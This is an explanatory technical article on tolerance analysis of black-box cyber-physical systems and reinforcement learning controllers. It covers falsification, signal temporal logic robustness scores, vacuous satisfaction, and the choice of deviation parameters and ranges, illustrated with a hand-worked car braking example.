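# Simulation-based tolerance analysis of black-box cyber-physical systems and reinforcement learning controllers

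## Why test a hidden controller by changing the system around it

Tolerance analysis is the study of how far a physical system's parameters can move from their expected values before its controller breaks a stated safety requirement. It applies to cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes controlled by software, such as a car with cruise control, a drone, a medical pump or a ship that steers itself. The parameters include mass, friction, motor strength, sensor error and delay. An engineer designs the software around one set of values, called the nominal point. The machine in service never has exactly those values, and its parameters keep drifting as tyres wear and loads change.

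The software part is the controller. It takes in observations, such as speed and the distance to the car in front, and outputs actions, such as throttle, brake and steering. Control engineers call the physical part the plant. The two form a loop, called the controlled system, in which each action changes the plant's state and the new state produces the next observation, many times a second. Safety depends on the whole loop. With the same controller, a braking command that stops an empty van in time may not stop a full one.

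A simulator is a program that computes what the loop would do. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as a function that takes an initial state and an input signal over time and returns an output signal over time. Each such computation is called a run. Mass and friction are numbers in the program, so an analyst can raise the mass by 10% and run the same controller again within seconds or minutes, without risk.

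Many of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheme. At each step, the learner, or agent, receives the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward, often with later rewards counting for less. The result is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a controller, which turns observations into actions.

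### Why the analyst cannot simply read the controller

Analysts often can't determine what a controller tolerates by examining its internals. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A white box is a system that an analyst can describe analytically, and a grey box lies in between. Because the definition includes complexity, a neural network can be a black box even when the analyst has all its weights. Analysts have used the weights of small networks to prove properties about them, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this, and Corso and colleagues leave them to black-box validation.

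The plant can be just as opaque. In reinforcement learning, the transition function gives the probability that an action takes the system from one state to another. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, assume that this function is unknown, as it usually is for real systems. A physics simulator can compute the next state, but it doesn't provide an equation that can be analyzed algebraically. Even a perfectly readable controller would not help much, because the analysis would still lack an equation for the plant.

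Controllers may also be hidden for commercial reasons. A ship's propulsion, navigation and collision avoidance may come from different firms, and Sitorus and colleagues describe how those firms can supply models of their subsystems as compiled code that hides the algorithm and protects their intellectual property. Outsiders see only the inputs and outputs that the models exchange at fixed instants. Regulators often can't see a system's internals either. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around certification in which an authority judges a robot only by its observable behaviour.

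In all of these cases, the analyst can still run the system and watch what it does, leaving the controller unchanged while varying what surrounds it, such as the vehicle's mass, the road's grip, the strength of the brakes, or the starting conditions.

### Testing, falsification and verification

*Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) defines testing, verification and falsification in terms that later authors still use. All three concern a system with a set of possible parameter values, a set of possible inputs, and a property that should hold. Testing checks the property for a finite selection of parameter values and inputs. Verification proves it for every parameter value and input in those sets, which may be infinite. Falsification searches the full sets for one parameter value and one input that together break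 the property.

However many tests an engineer runs, a system with continuous parameters remains "almost everywhere, untested", as Kapinski and colleagues put it. A vehicle's mass, for example, can take infinitely many values between 1,000 and 1,200 kg, and a thousand tests cover only a thousand of them.

Falsification uses the same simulations but chooses each one to try to cause a failure. A property holds everywhere exactly when no violating pair exists, so finding one such pair settles the verification question and gives the engineer a specific case to debug. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that the property holds, because it may have missed one. A safety property states that some bad event never happens, so one finite run in which it happens is enough to refute it.

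Choosing a method largely means trading the size of model it can handle against how completely it covers the model's behaviours. Kapinski and colleagues place the methods on a chart, which they admit is subjective. Simulation handles models of any size but shows one behaviour at a time. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the loop could reach, so it can cover all behaviours over a limited time, but it copes badly with detailed models. Falsification falls between the two. In 2016, Kapinski and colleagues knew of no mature tool that could verify a detailed industrial model with its plant included. Ten years later, Sitorus and colleagues reproduce the chart as a fair picture of the field.

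### What a proof would need

Proof works on small, open systems, such as a simple braking controller. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to stop a car in front of a stationary obstacle in the driving simulator CARLA. They then proved the highest speed at which the car stays safe for different ranges of starting distance. For example, the limit was 26 m/s when the car started 90 to 100 m from the obstacle, and 4 m/s when it started 10 to 20 m away.

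Proving the theorem required equations for the car and the weights of the network, which had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons. CARLA does not supply the equations in a usable form, so the researchers fitted a linear model with two state variables, distance and speed, and added a second small network to convert brake force into acceleration. They checked the fitted model by comparing its runs with CARLA's. The theorem is therefore about the fitted model, and only ordinary testing links that model to the simulated car.

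Error also builds up with each time step. A reachability tool encloses all the states possible at one step in a simple shape, then computes where that shape can go next. The shape is always a little too big, and the next step starts from the excess. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes how combining the analysis of network and plant in this way often makes the errors compound rapidly. In the braking case, Tran and colleagues found that two older kinds of enclosure became useless after two time steps. Their own stayed tight for 50 steps and took 831 seconds in its exact form and 104 seconds in its approximate one.

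Verification tools have improved since, but they still handle only small systems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 time steps, and networks of roughly 50 to 500 neurons. Every problem includes the full network, the equations of motion, a box of starting states and a fixed horizon. The paper's new method, the best of the six, handles ten problems and certifies six of the eight whose requirement holds. None of the six settles the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. The paper concludes that scalability "remains the central obstacle". *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise reports that the most precise reachability methods scale poorly. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls direct verification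 intractable for motion planners with millions of neurons.

The formal set-up that Akinwande and colleagues use allows perturbations, but the unicycle is the only benchmark for which they list a nonzero one, a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in the speed equation. A certificate obtained this way covers the plant only at, or extremely near, its nominal point. To analyse tolerance, such as how much weaker the motors may get, the tool would have to enclose a wider set, which makes an already hard computation harder.

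Simulation does not replace proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) argues that safety-critical uses need guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot provide, and that seems right. If the network is small and the equations are available, an engineer should try for a proof. Black-box analysis is for the many cases where the network is too large or the equations are unavailable.

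### Why a good training score does not settle it

A reinforcement-learning controller is trained to maximize a reward, which can differ considerably from the requirement the controller must meet. A controller that earned a high reward in training can therefore still be unsafe.

Tran and colleagues trained a braking controller with a reward that penalises a collision by 0.01 times its impulse. Stopping more than 5 m from the obstacle loses 20 points, plus 1.6 for every metre beyond the 5. A collision with an impulse of 1,000 loses 10 points and a safe stop at 6 m loses 21.6, so the light collision scores better than the cautious stop. Their safety requirement is separate from the reward and says that at every step the car must have more time before impact than a full-strength stop would take. In the run they plot, the trained controller stops 1.88 m short of the obstacle, but nobody could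 have inferred that from the reward formula.

Zhang and colleagues argue that turning a requirement into a reward takes expertise and a lot of manual adjustment, and that some requirements cannot be translated directly. They give the example of a vehicle that "must come to a stop in the next 3 seconds". This requirement concerns the timing of behaviour over a period, whereas a reward scores individual states. They instead write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time.

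A controller trained with only one mass and one friction value may also fit those values closely and do badly at slightly different ones. A high score at the trained values doesn't rule this out. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the parameters between training runs so that the controller has to handle many versions of the system. This can help, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such training methods generally come with no formal guarantee of tolerance. Someone still has to measure how much change the finished controller can tolerate.

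### The CarRun car

Zhang and colleagues explain the measurement with CarRun, a driving task from the open-source collection Bullet-Safety-Gym. A small four-wheeled car, based on MIT's Racecar, has to drive down an avenue between two boundaries. The car can pass through the boundaries, but doing so breaks the requirement, as does exceeding a speed limit. The requirement is that |y| < C₁ and |v| < C₂ at every moment, where y is the car's sideways position, v is its velocity, and C₁ and C₂ are fixed thresholds.

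The two parameters that can change are a turn multiplier, which scales the controller's steering command, and a speed multiplier, which scales its speed command. With a larger speed multiplier, the same controller output makes the car accelerate harder. The nominal values are 20.0 for the turn multiplier and 0.5 for the speed multiplier. (One passage of the paper calls the second a steering multiplier, but in the set-up it is the speed multiplier.) The multipliers represent the actuation problems that arise when a controller is moved from the simulator to a real vehicle. At the nominal values, the controller keeps the car between the boundaries in all the runs shown. With different multipliers, the same controller drives erratically and crosses a boundary in at least one run.

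A deviation, written δ, is a change of this kind in the system's parameters. The controller tolerates a deviation if the controlled system still meets its requirement under that deviation, and the tolerance set contains every tolerated deviation. For Zhang and colleagues, the system meets its requirement only if no possible run violates it, however unlikely that run is.

The main goal is to find the violation nearest to the nominal point, whose distance from that point is the tolerance radius. Small departures are more likely in practice, and a designer who can afford only one round of retraining would want to deal with those first. Finding a violation far from the nominal point is of little use, because almost any controller will fail if the steering is wrong enough.

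### Where the idea comes from

Control theory has long had measures of how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable, such as gain and phase margins. The notion of tolerance used here comes from the study of systems with finitely many states. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) noted in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* that earlier work mostly took a perturbation as given and checked whether a controller could tolerate it. They instead asked which perturbations an existing controller can tolerate. They model a system as a list of states with permitted moves, or transitions, between them, and a perturbation as a set of extra transitions that the designer had not planned for.

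In one example, two drones are at a building. The first has to look around without being caught by the second, which is expected to patrol clockwise. Controller 1 keeps the first drone mostly at one spot, with occasional trips when the patrol is far enough away. Controller 2 keeps it two steps behind the patrol. Both are safe if the patrol flies clockwise, but if it turns and flies counter-clockwise, only controller 1 remains safe. Ordinary verification against the expected patrol passes both controllers, so it does not reveal this difference.

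*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) applied a closely related definition to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. The requirement was that a metal part called the flattener be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. The paper's models of the Therac-25 and another machine, the Therac-20, both meet this requirement when the nurse enters the expected sequence of keystrokes. Computing which unexpected keystrokes each model could tolerate showed that the Therac-25 was strictly less robust. The comparison exposed a critical software bug, and fixing it made the two machines equally robust. This is probably the best argument for the approach, since a standard check had found nothing wrong.

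Extra transitions suit keystrokes and patrol routes, but they are an awkward way to describe brakes that have lost a tenth of their strength. In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) replaced them with numerical parameters such as mass and force, so that a deviation became a point in the space of those parameters. They called the property robustness and intended it for both classical and learned controllers. In their example, a controller moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The pole stays up with a 1 kg cart and a push of 10 newtons, but falls when the same controller uses a push of 20 newtons. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues concentrated on learned controllers and renamed the property tolerance.

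For a finite system, one can compute the complete set of tolerable perturbations. Zhang and colleagues call this computation intractable when the system has continuous parameters, random behaviour and a neural network in the loop, especially since the set can have any shape and may consist of separate pieces. They instead take an estimate of the tolerance set and search it for a counterexample. The search finds particular perturbations that the controller cannot withstand, although tolerance is still defined by all those it can.

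### A braking example to check by hand

CarRun needs a physics simulator, so a smaller example makes the steps easier to follow. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The car's controller is a vendor's sealed unit. Outsiders know only that it starts to brake 15 m from the obstacle and commands a deceleration of 5 m/s². The car's speed v at the 15 m mark varies between 9 and 11 m/s from run to run.

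Two parameters can deviate. Brake strength g is a multiplier on the command (it has nothing to do with gravity), with a nominal value of 1, so the car really decelerates at 5g. Delay τ is the time in seconds between the command and the moment the brakes bite, nominally 0. During the delay the car covers vτ metres. After that it needs v²/(2 × 5g) metres to stop, which is the usual formula for constant deceleration. In total:

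distance used = vτ + v²/(10g)

At the nominal point, a car arriving at 10 m/s needs 100/10 = 10 m to stop, which leaves 5 m to spare. At the same speed, brakes at 80 per cent of their strength raise the distance to 12.5 m. A further delay of 0.2 s adds 2 m, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle. An analyst working with the sealed unit would not have this formula, only a simulator that returns the outcome for any given v, g and τ.

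## Stating the requirement and scoring a run

A simulator returns a series of numbers for each run. To decide from them whether the run is safe, an analyst needs a requirement that specifies the quantity to watch, its limit, and the period over which the limit applies. A formula in signal temporal logic (STL) specifies all three. It also gives each run a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it.

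### Writing the formula

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality such as v < 5 that is true or false at a given instant. Analysts combine predicates using "not", "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and three operators that apply over a window of future time. "Always" (□) means a formula holds at every instant in the window. "Eventually" (◇) means it holds at at least one instant. "φ until ψ" means ψ becomes true at some instant in the window and φ holds up to that instant. Brackets give the window in seconds from now, and a formula without brackets covers the whole run.

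The CarRun requirement becomes □(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂). Zhang and colleagues could not write the requirement to stop within 3 seconds directly as a reward. If any speed below 0.1 m/s counts as stopped, the formula for that requirement is ◇[0,3](v < 0.1). However, a car that stops for an instant and drives on also satisfies this formula. If the car must stay stopped for 10 seconds, the formula becomes ◇[0,3] □[0,10](v < 0.1).

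The score follows the structure of the formula from the inside out:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| f > c | f − c |
| f < c | c − f |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two scores |
| □ φ | the lowest score of φ in the window |
| ◇ φ | the highest score of φ in the window |
| φ until ψ | for each instant in the window, the lower of ψ's score then and φ's lowest score up to then; the highest of these results counts |

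*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that computes such scores. In one of its examples, a controller's output must never exceed 1.1. A run that peaks just below the limit scores +0.048, and a run that overshoots it scores −0.198. The scores show how close each run came to the limit, which a pass or fail would not.

### A trace scored by hand

Suppose a car must stay within 2 m of the centre line and below 5 m/s. A made-up run, sampled once a second, looks like this:

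| Time (s) | Sideways position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Room to the boundary (m) | Room to the speed limit (m/s) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The score for the "always" requirement is the lowest entry in the last column, so ρ = 0.2. "Eventually slower than 2.5 m/s" scores 1.5, reached at the last sample. "Within the boundaries until slower than 2.5 m/s" scores 0.6 because only the last sample meets the speed condition, with a score of 1.5, and the car had come within 0.6 m of the boundary before then.

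*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score is Lipschitz continuous whenever the predicates are, meaning that a change in the signal changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In this trace the multiple is 1, so the "always" score cannot fall below zero if no position or speed shifts by more than 0.2.

A signal with a score of exactly zero may satisfy or violate the requirement. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) constructs a sequence of formulas that a signal satisfies with positive scores, but the sequence converges to a formula that the signal violates with a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues count zero as a pass. An analyst who wants to exclude zero can tighten the limit slightly.

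For the braking car the requirement is □(d > 0), where d is the distance to the obstacle. The distance only shrinks until the car stops, so the lowest value is the gap that remains at the end:

ρ = 15 − vτ − v²/(10g)

The nominal car arriving at 10 m/s, for example, scores 5. The score can go below zero only if the simulator lets the car continue through the obstacle. If the simulated car stopped on impact, d would never become negative, and a light bump and a fatal crash would both score zero. CarRun avoids this problem because the car can drive through its boundaries.

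### Strict satisfaction and the worst-case score

One run cannot show whether the controller tolerates a deviation, because the speed at the 15 m mark varies. Zhang and colleagues therefore require strict satisfaction: every possible run under the deviation must score at least zero. The worst-case score Γ condenses this into one number:

Γ(δ) = the lowest ρ over all runs possible under δ

At the nominal point, the braking car scores 6.9 from 9 m/s, 5 from 10 m/s and 2.9 from 11 m/s, so Γ = 2.9. With brakes at 80 per cent and no delay, the scores fall to 4.875, 2.5 and −0.125, so Γ = −0.125. The controller therefore does not tolerate this deviation, even though the car starting at 10 m/s still stops with 2.5 m to spare.

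Strict satisfaction can be impossible if the noise has no upper limit. Suppose the sealed unit detects the 15 m mark with a sensor whose error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A nominal car arriving at 11 m/s hits the obstacle if it starts braking more than 2.9 m late. That takes an error of more than 5.8 standard deviations, which happens about three times in a billion runs. Because an error of any size is possible, Γ has no lower limit even at the nominal point, and the tolerance set is empty. An analyst who makes 10,000 runs will almost certainly see no failures.

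One remedy is to bound the noise. Das and colleagues require the formula to hold for every disturbance that never exceeds a stated size, and define resilience as the largest size for which this holds. If the sensor error in the example can't exceed 1.5 m, Γ at the nominal point is 1.4. The bound is then part of the claim, so it needs justification.

The other remedy is a probabilistic requirement, for instance that 99 per cent of runs score at least zero. A single failing run doesn't refute it, so the analyst has to estimate how often failures occur. The verdict therefore depends on how likely each starting condition is, which strict satisfaction ignores. If arrival speeds are spread evenly between 9 and 11 m/s, about 2.3 per cent of runs fail with brakes at 80 per cent. The controller tolerates that deviation under a 95 per cent requirement but not under a 99 per cent one.

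A failure rate also does not measure how bad the failures are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that a policy can keep its average safety cost within budget and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. They measure the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. The logic itself can also account for uncertainty. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) includes a measure of risk in its predicates, while Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, replace the single robustness value with an interval that has a probabilistic guarantee. Zhang and colleagues say that their method could use a probabilistic evaluation in place of the strict Γ, but leave this to future work.

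### What the minimum hides

The "always" score depends only on the worst moment of a run. In the trace above, the car could have driven at 4.8 m/s for the whole run and still scored 0.2. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard score doesn't distinguish a single glitch from repeated violations. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares two cars passing a broken-down vehicle. Both stray equally far over the lane boundary and get the same score from the lane-keeping formula, although only one returns to its lane. Both cars fail under strict satisfaction, but the identical scores become a problem when an engineer wants to rank violations by severity.

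### Predicates in different units

The last column of the trace compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. If speed is measured in km/h, the limit is 18 and the room at 3 seconds is 0.72 instead of 0.2. The lowest entry is then the 0.6 m of sideways room at 2 seconds, so the score triples and the worst moment changes even though the car's motion is the same.

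Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example requires a speed above 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm, so the score at each instant is the higher of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 10, the two terms are 1,000 and −10. The speed can then change by any realistic amount without affecting the score, which can mislead a search guided by that score. Measuring engine rotation in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times larger.

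Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, say that a score built from mixed units has no direct physical meaning, and suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. Each predicate has to be scaled by its own range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives a case where speed runs from 0 to 120 and engine speed from 0 to 4,800 rpm. If the speed limit is 50 and a run's top speed is 5, the margin is 45. Scaling that margin by the range of the rpm predicate gives about 0.02, which makes the run look close to a violation. Dividing it by 50, the largest margin the speed predicate allows, gives 0.9.

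Multiplying a predicate's score by a positive number never changes its sign, and taking minima and maxima doesn't either. Scaling therefore leaves every pass and violation unchanged, but it changes which runs look close to failure and in which direction the score falls.

### Passing without being tested

According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, most requirements in industry have the form "always, if a trigger occurs, a countermeasure follows". This is logically equivalent to "always, either no trigger occurs or a countermeasure follows", so a run without a trigger passes, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

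A run can satisfy a requirement without testing it. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer any request signal of 3 or more with a grant signal of 3 or more within 5 seconds. In one run the request never gets above 2. The run scores +1, but this is only the distance between the request and its threshold, and doesn't measure the system's ability to answer. They therefore treat inputs and outputs separately. Output robustness holds the input fixed and scores only the response. It is infinite for this run, which shows that the requirement was never tested. Input vacuity measures how far the input could change before the system had to respond, which here is 1.

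Trained controllers can produce the same effect by avoiding the trigger. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained policies on Taxi, a grid world in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger, with an added rule that a cab entering a maintenance-warning state must later visit a maintenance point. Under all three reward schemes, every learned policy met the specification by never entering the warning state. Avoiding that state may be sensible, but it provides no evidence that the cab would go for maintenance after a warning. Bacchiani tests for this by treating the required response as impossible and checking whether the successful run still passes, which would show that the pass did not depend on the response.

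A deviation can also prevent a rule's condition from ever being met. If a rule applies only above 10 m/s, a system whose motor is too weak to reach that speed will satisfy the rule in every run, and the tolerance set will appear to include very weak motors. Analysts should therefore report, next to the score, how many runs at each deviation met the condition.

Ending the run early can have a similar effect. *ScanSTL* (2026), which computes scores for recorded signals, cuts time windows off where the recording ends. If that leaves a window empty, an "always" over it scores plus infinity and an "eventually" scores minus infinity. A car that crashes after 4 seconds therefore gets a perfect score on any speed limit that applies only from second 5 to second 10. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) found the same distortion in safety costs on a task with a simulated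 hopping robot, the only task it tested in which episodes could end early. Early in training, the method TRPO-Lag had lower total costs than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter, and a measure that accounts for episode length reversed the ranking.

A controller can also satisfy a safety requirement by doing nothing. A CarRun car that never leaves the start stays between the boundaries and under the speed limit, so by the safety formula alone the controller tolerates a speed multiplier of almost zero. Adding "eventually reaches the end of the avenue" rules this out, and *CORE-RL* (2026) likewise uses a failure measure that combines task and safety. A slow car then counts as a violation along with a dangerous one, so it is better to score the two formulas separately as well.

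### Cumulative, averaged and smoothed scores

Some requirements concern total duration. Chen and colleagues cite IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting generators to the power grid, which allows voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total in any minute. Standard STL cannot add up separate episodes, so they add an operator that requires a formula to hold for at least a given total time within a window. They leave the scoring of ordinary formulas unchanged. The new operator's score is still a margin in voltage, so it doesn't show how many milliseconds remain.

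Other proposals change the scoring rules. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) averages the score over the time window, so an "eventually" requirement scores higher the sooner the event happens. Under the standard rule, a car can get the same score whether it stops after one second or three.

Averaging can make the score harder to interpret. Four samples with a margin of 2 and one with a margin of −1 have a simple mean of 1.4, which is positive despite the violation. More careful averages avoid that error but can still obscure the size of a failure. Halder and colleagues give an example with two requirements joined by "and", one broken by 100 and the other met by 0.1. A power-mean score gives −50, while the standard rule gives −100.

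Smoothed scores replace the minimum with a formula that gradient-based methods can differentiate. *STLCG++* (2025) lists two common formulas, both of which approach the true minimum as a setting called temperature rises. At a temperature of 1, they can err in opposite directions. The softmax version turns margins of −0.1 and 0.2 into about +0.03, a passing score despite the violation, while the log-sum-exp version turns margins of 0.2 and 0.6 into about −0.31, a failing score although both margins are positive.

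Halder and colleagues call a score sound if a non-negative value guarantees that the run meets the requirement, and reverse sound if a negative value guarantees that it doesn't. Tolerance analysis needs both properties because it reports a deviation as a violation when the score is negative and accepts it otherwise. Their measure keeps both by combining the size and duration of a violation inside each predicate and leaving the minimum and maximum unchanged. If a measure lacks either property, it is safer to use it to rank runs or guide the search, and to recompute the standard score before reporting a violation.

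## Choosing the deviations, their ranges and a measure of distance

The braking example has few parameters besides brake strength and delay, so those two were easy to choose. A real car has hundreds of parameters, so an analyst has to decide which of them may deviate, by how much, and how to compare a change in one with a change in another. Different choices can produce quite different tolerance radii for the same controller.

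### A system for every deviation

Zhang and colleagues describe the plant as a family of systems, one for each deviation δ. Each δ has its own transition function T^δ and its own distribution over initial states I^δ. The controller and the possible states and actions are the same for every δ. The vector δ lists the parameter values after the change, so CarRun's nominal point is δ0 = [20, 0.5], and the size of a deviation is the distance from δ to δ0.

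For the braking car, δ = (g, τ) and δ0 = (1, 0). Both parameters change how the car moves after the command, so they act through the transition function. The starting distribution, which may also change with δ, gives arrival speeds from 9 to 11 m/s. If a downhill approach widened this range to 9–12 m/s, the worst-case score with perfect brakes would drop from 2.9 to 0.6.

An analyst could instead make arrival speed a third parameter with a nominal value of 10 m/s. Each δ would then have a single arrival speed, and Γ at the nominal point would rise from 2.9 to 5 with no change to the car. It is usually better to leave quantities that vary from run to run in the starting distribution, where Γ covers all their values, and to reserve δ for quantities that stay constant for a given car or day.

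Delays and sensor errors require extra information in the state. In the standard model the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still matters, as Sitorus and colleagues point out. This includes brake commands that haven't taken effect yet. With a time step of 0.05 s and a delay of 0.2 s, the simulator has to keep the last four commands as part of the state. For a sensor error, it has to keep the reading alongside the true value.

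### Where deviations enter the loop

Zhang and colleagues name four kinds of deviation: internal (a vehicle's mass), environmental (wind), observation (sensor error) and actuation (steering error). Timing makes a fifth. Their 2024 benchmark has six systems with 17 parameters:

| System | Parameters that can deviate | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | mass of the cart, mass of the pole, length of the pole; force of the push | internal; actuation |
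| Lunar-Lander (landing a spacecraft) | wind, turbulence, gravity | environmental |
| Car-Circle (driving round a circle between walls) | driving force, speed multiplier, steering multiplier | actuation |
| CarRun | speed multiplier, turn multiplier | actuation |
| Adaptive cruise control | mass of the car; lowest and highest acceleration of the car in front | internal; environmental |
| Water tank (holding a water level) | flow rate in, flow rate out | actuation |

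None of the 17 is a sensor error or a delay, so the benchmark's results are no evidence about either. The 2023 version by Zhang and colleagues did include sensor errors, in a fuel controller released by Toyota that relies on measurements of air flow and the air-fuel ratio, but that version had no delay parameter. That omission matters because in the braking example, a delay of 0.27 s is enough to cause a collision at 11 m/s, even with perfect brakes.

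Different causes can have the same effect on the control loop. A car that is 25 per cent heavier, with the same braking force, decelerates at 80 per cent of the expected rate, and so does a car of normal weight whose brakes have lost a fifth of their force. Both cases correspond to g = 0.8. Using one parameter for both keeps the number of parameters down, but an engineer who finds a violation at 0.8 still has to work out whether to limit the load or replace the brakes.

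### Fixed offsets and changes during a run

Every parameter in the benchmark keeps one value for the whole run, but many real faults change during a run. Suppose the braking car arrives at 11 m/s, and its brakes have full strength for half of the speed drop and 60 per cent for the other half. If the weak half comes second, as with brakes that overheat, the car takes 9.1 m to slow to 5.5 m/s and another 5.0 m to stop, so it stops after 14.1 m, short of the obstacle. If the weak half comes first, as with wet discs that dry out, the car takes 15.1 m just to slow to 5.5 m/s, and it crashes.

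One can always find a constant multiplier that reproduces a particular stop, but for the overheating brakes its value depends on the starting speed. It is 0.86 for the stop from 11 m/s and 0.80 for a stop from 9 m/s in which the brakes again weaken at 5.5 m/s.

Multipliers also misrepresent faults that don't scale with the command. A brake that can't deliver more than 4 m/s² behaves like g = 0.8 when the controller commands 5 m/s². When the controller commands 3 m/s², the real brake delivers all of it, but the multiplier gives only 2.4. A valve stuck half open doesn't respond to the command, which no multiplier can reproduce. Modeling a range sensor that always reads 1 m too long takes an added offset, and modeling a loose connector that drops out intermittently takes a rule for when it drops out. Some errors in a simulator, such as a missing physical effect, don't correspond to any parameter.

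A constant δ can describe a fault that changes during the run if it includes parameters for the change, such as when the fault starts and how severe it becomes. A more general approach lets the disturbance take a new value at every step, but this makes the search far larger.

A controller that stays within tolerance at every constant strength of a deviation can exceed it when the strength varies. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They had the networks' weights, so they could calculate how far fog or darkness pushes the steering, on average along the road, at every strength between a clear image and the full condition. On their scale, values above 1 or below −1 exceed the tolerance. On an urban road, a network trained in mixed weather stayed within tolerance at every constant strength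 of fog and of night, and it kept its lane in the test drives. When the strength could differ at each of 133 points along the road, the worst values were 1.18 for fog and −1.21 for night. The patterns that produce these values push the steering the same way at every point, which real fog is unlikely to do, so the values are better read as worst-case bounds than as forecasts.

### Setting the ranges

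The analyst needs a minimum and a maximum value for each parameter. Good sources are measurements from a sample of machines, the tolerances on a component's data sheet, and the wear that the maintenance schedule allows before replacement.

In a made-up example for the braking car, new brakes may be 5 per cent below specified strength, pads at the replacement limit lose 30 per cent, and heat removes 25 per cent of what remains. The lowest brake strength is therefore 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.5 of the specified value. If the hydraulics take up to 0.3 s and the data link and processor up to 0.1 s each, the total delay is up to 0.5 s. The deviation range is then 0.5 to 1 for brake strength and 0 to 0.5 s for delay. This range is cautious because it allows for all the worst losses and delays occurring at once. The resulting rectangle may also contain combinations of strength and delay that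 never occur.

When measurements are missing, analysts take ranges from other sources. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) covers about 350 uncertain parameters of an energy model, with ranges taken mainly from published research and the output of other models. For the fuel controller, Zhang and colleagues used the range that Toyota supplied. They tried 1,200 deviations across two controllers and found no violation. This result is reassuring only if Toyota's range includes the sensor errors of real engines.

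Testing only the ends of a range can miss the most harmful deviation, which may not be the largest. Ghalan and colleagues calculated the steering bias of a network trained only in clear weather. In fog, the bias was 0.69 at full strength but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at 0.60. However, the intermediate images are blends of a clear and a degraded picture, and nobody has driven the car in them. The car also left its lane in drives at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the limit, so the calculation does not account for every failure.

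### Screening a long list of parameters

Each added parameter greatly enlarges the search space, so when there are many parameters, it helps to find out first which ones matter. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the Morris method as a common first step before an analysis that needs more computation.

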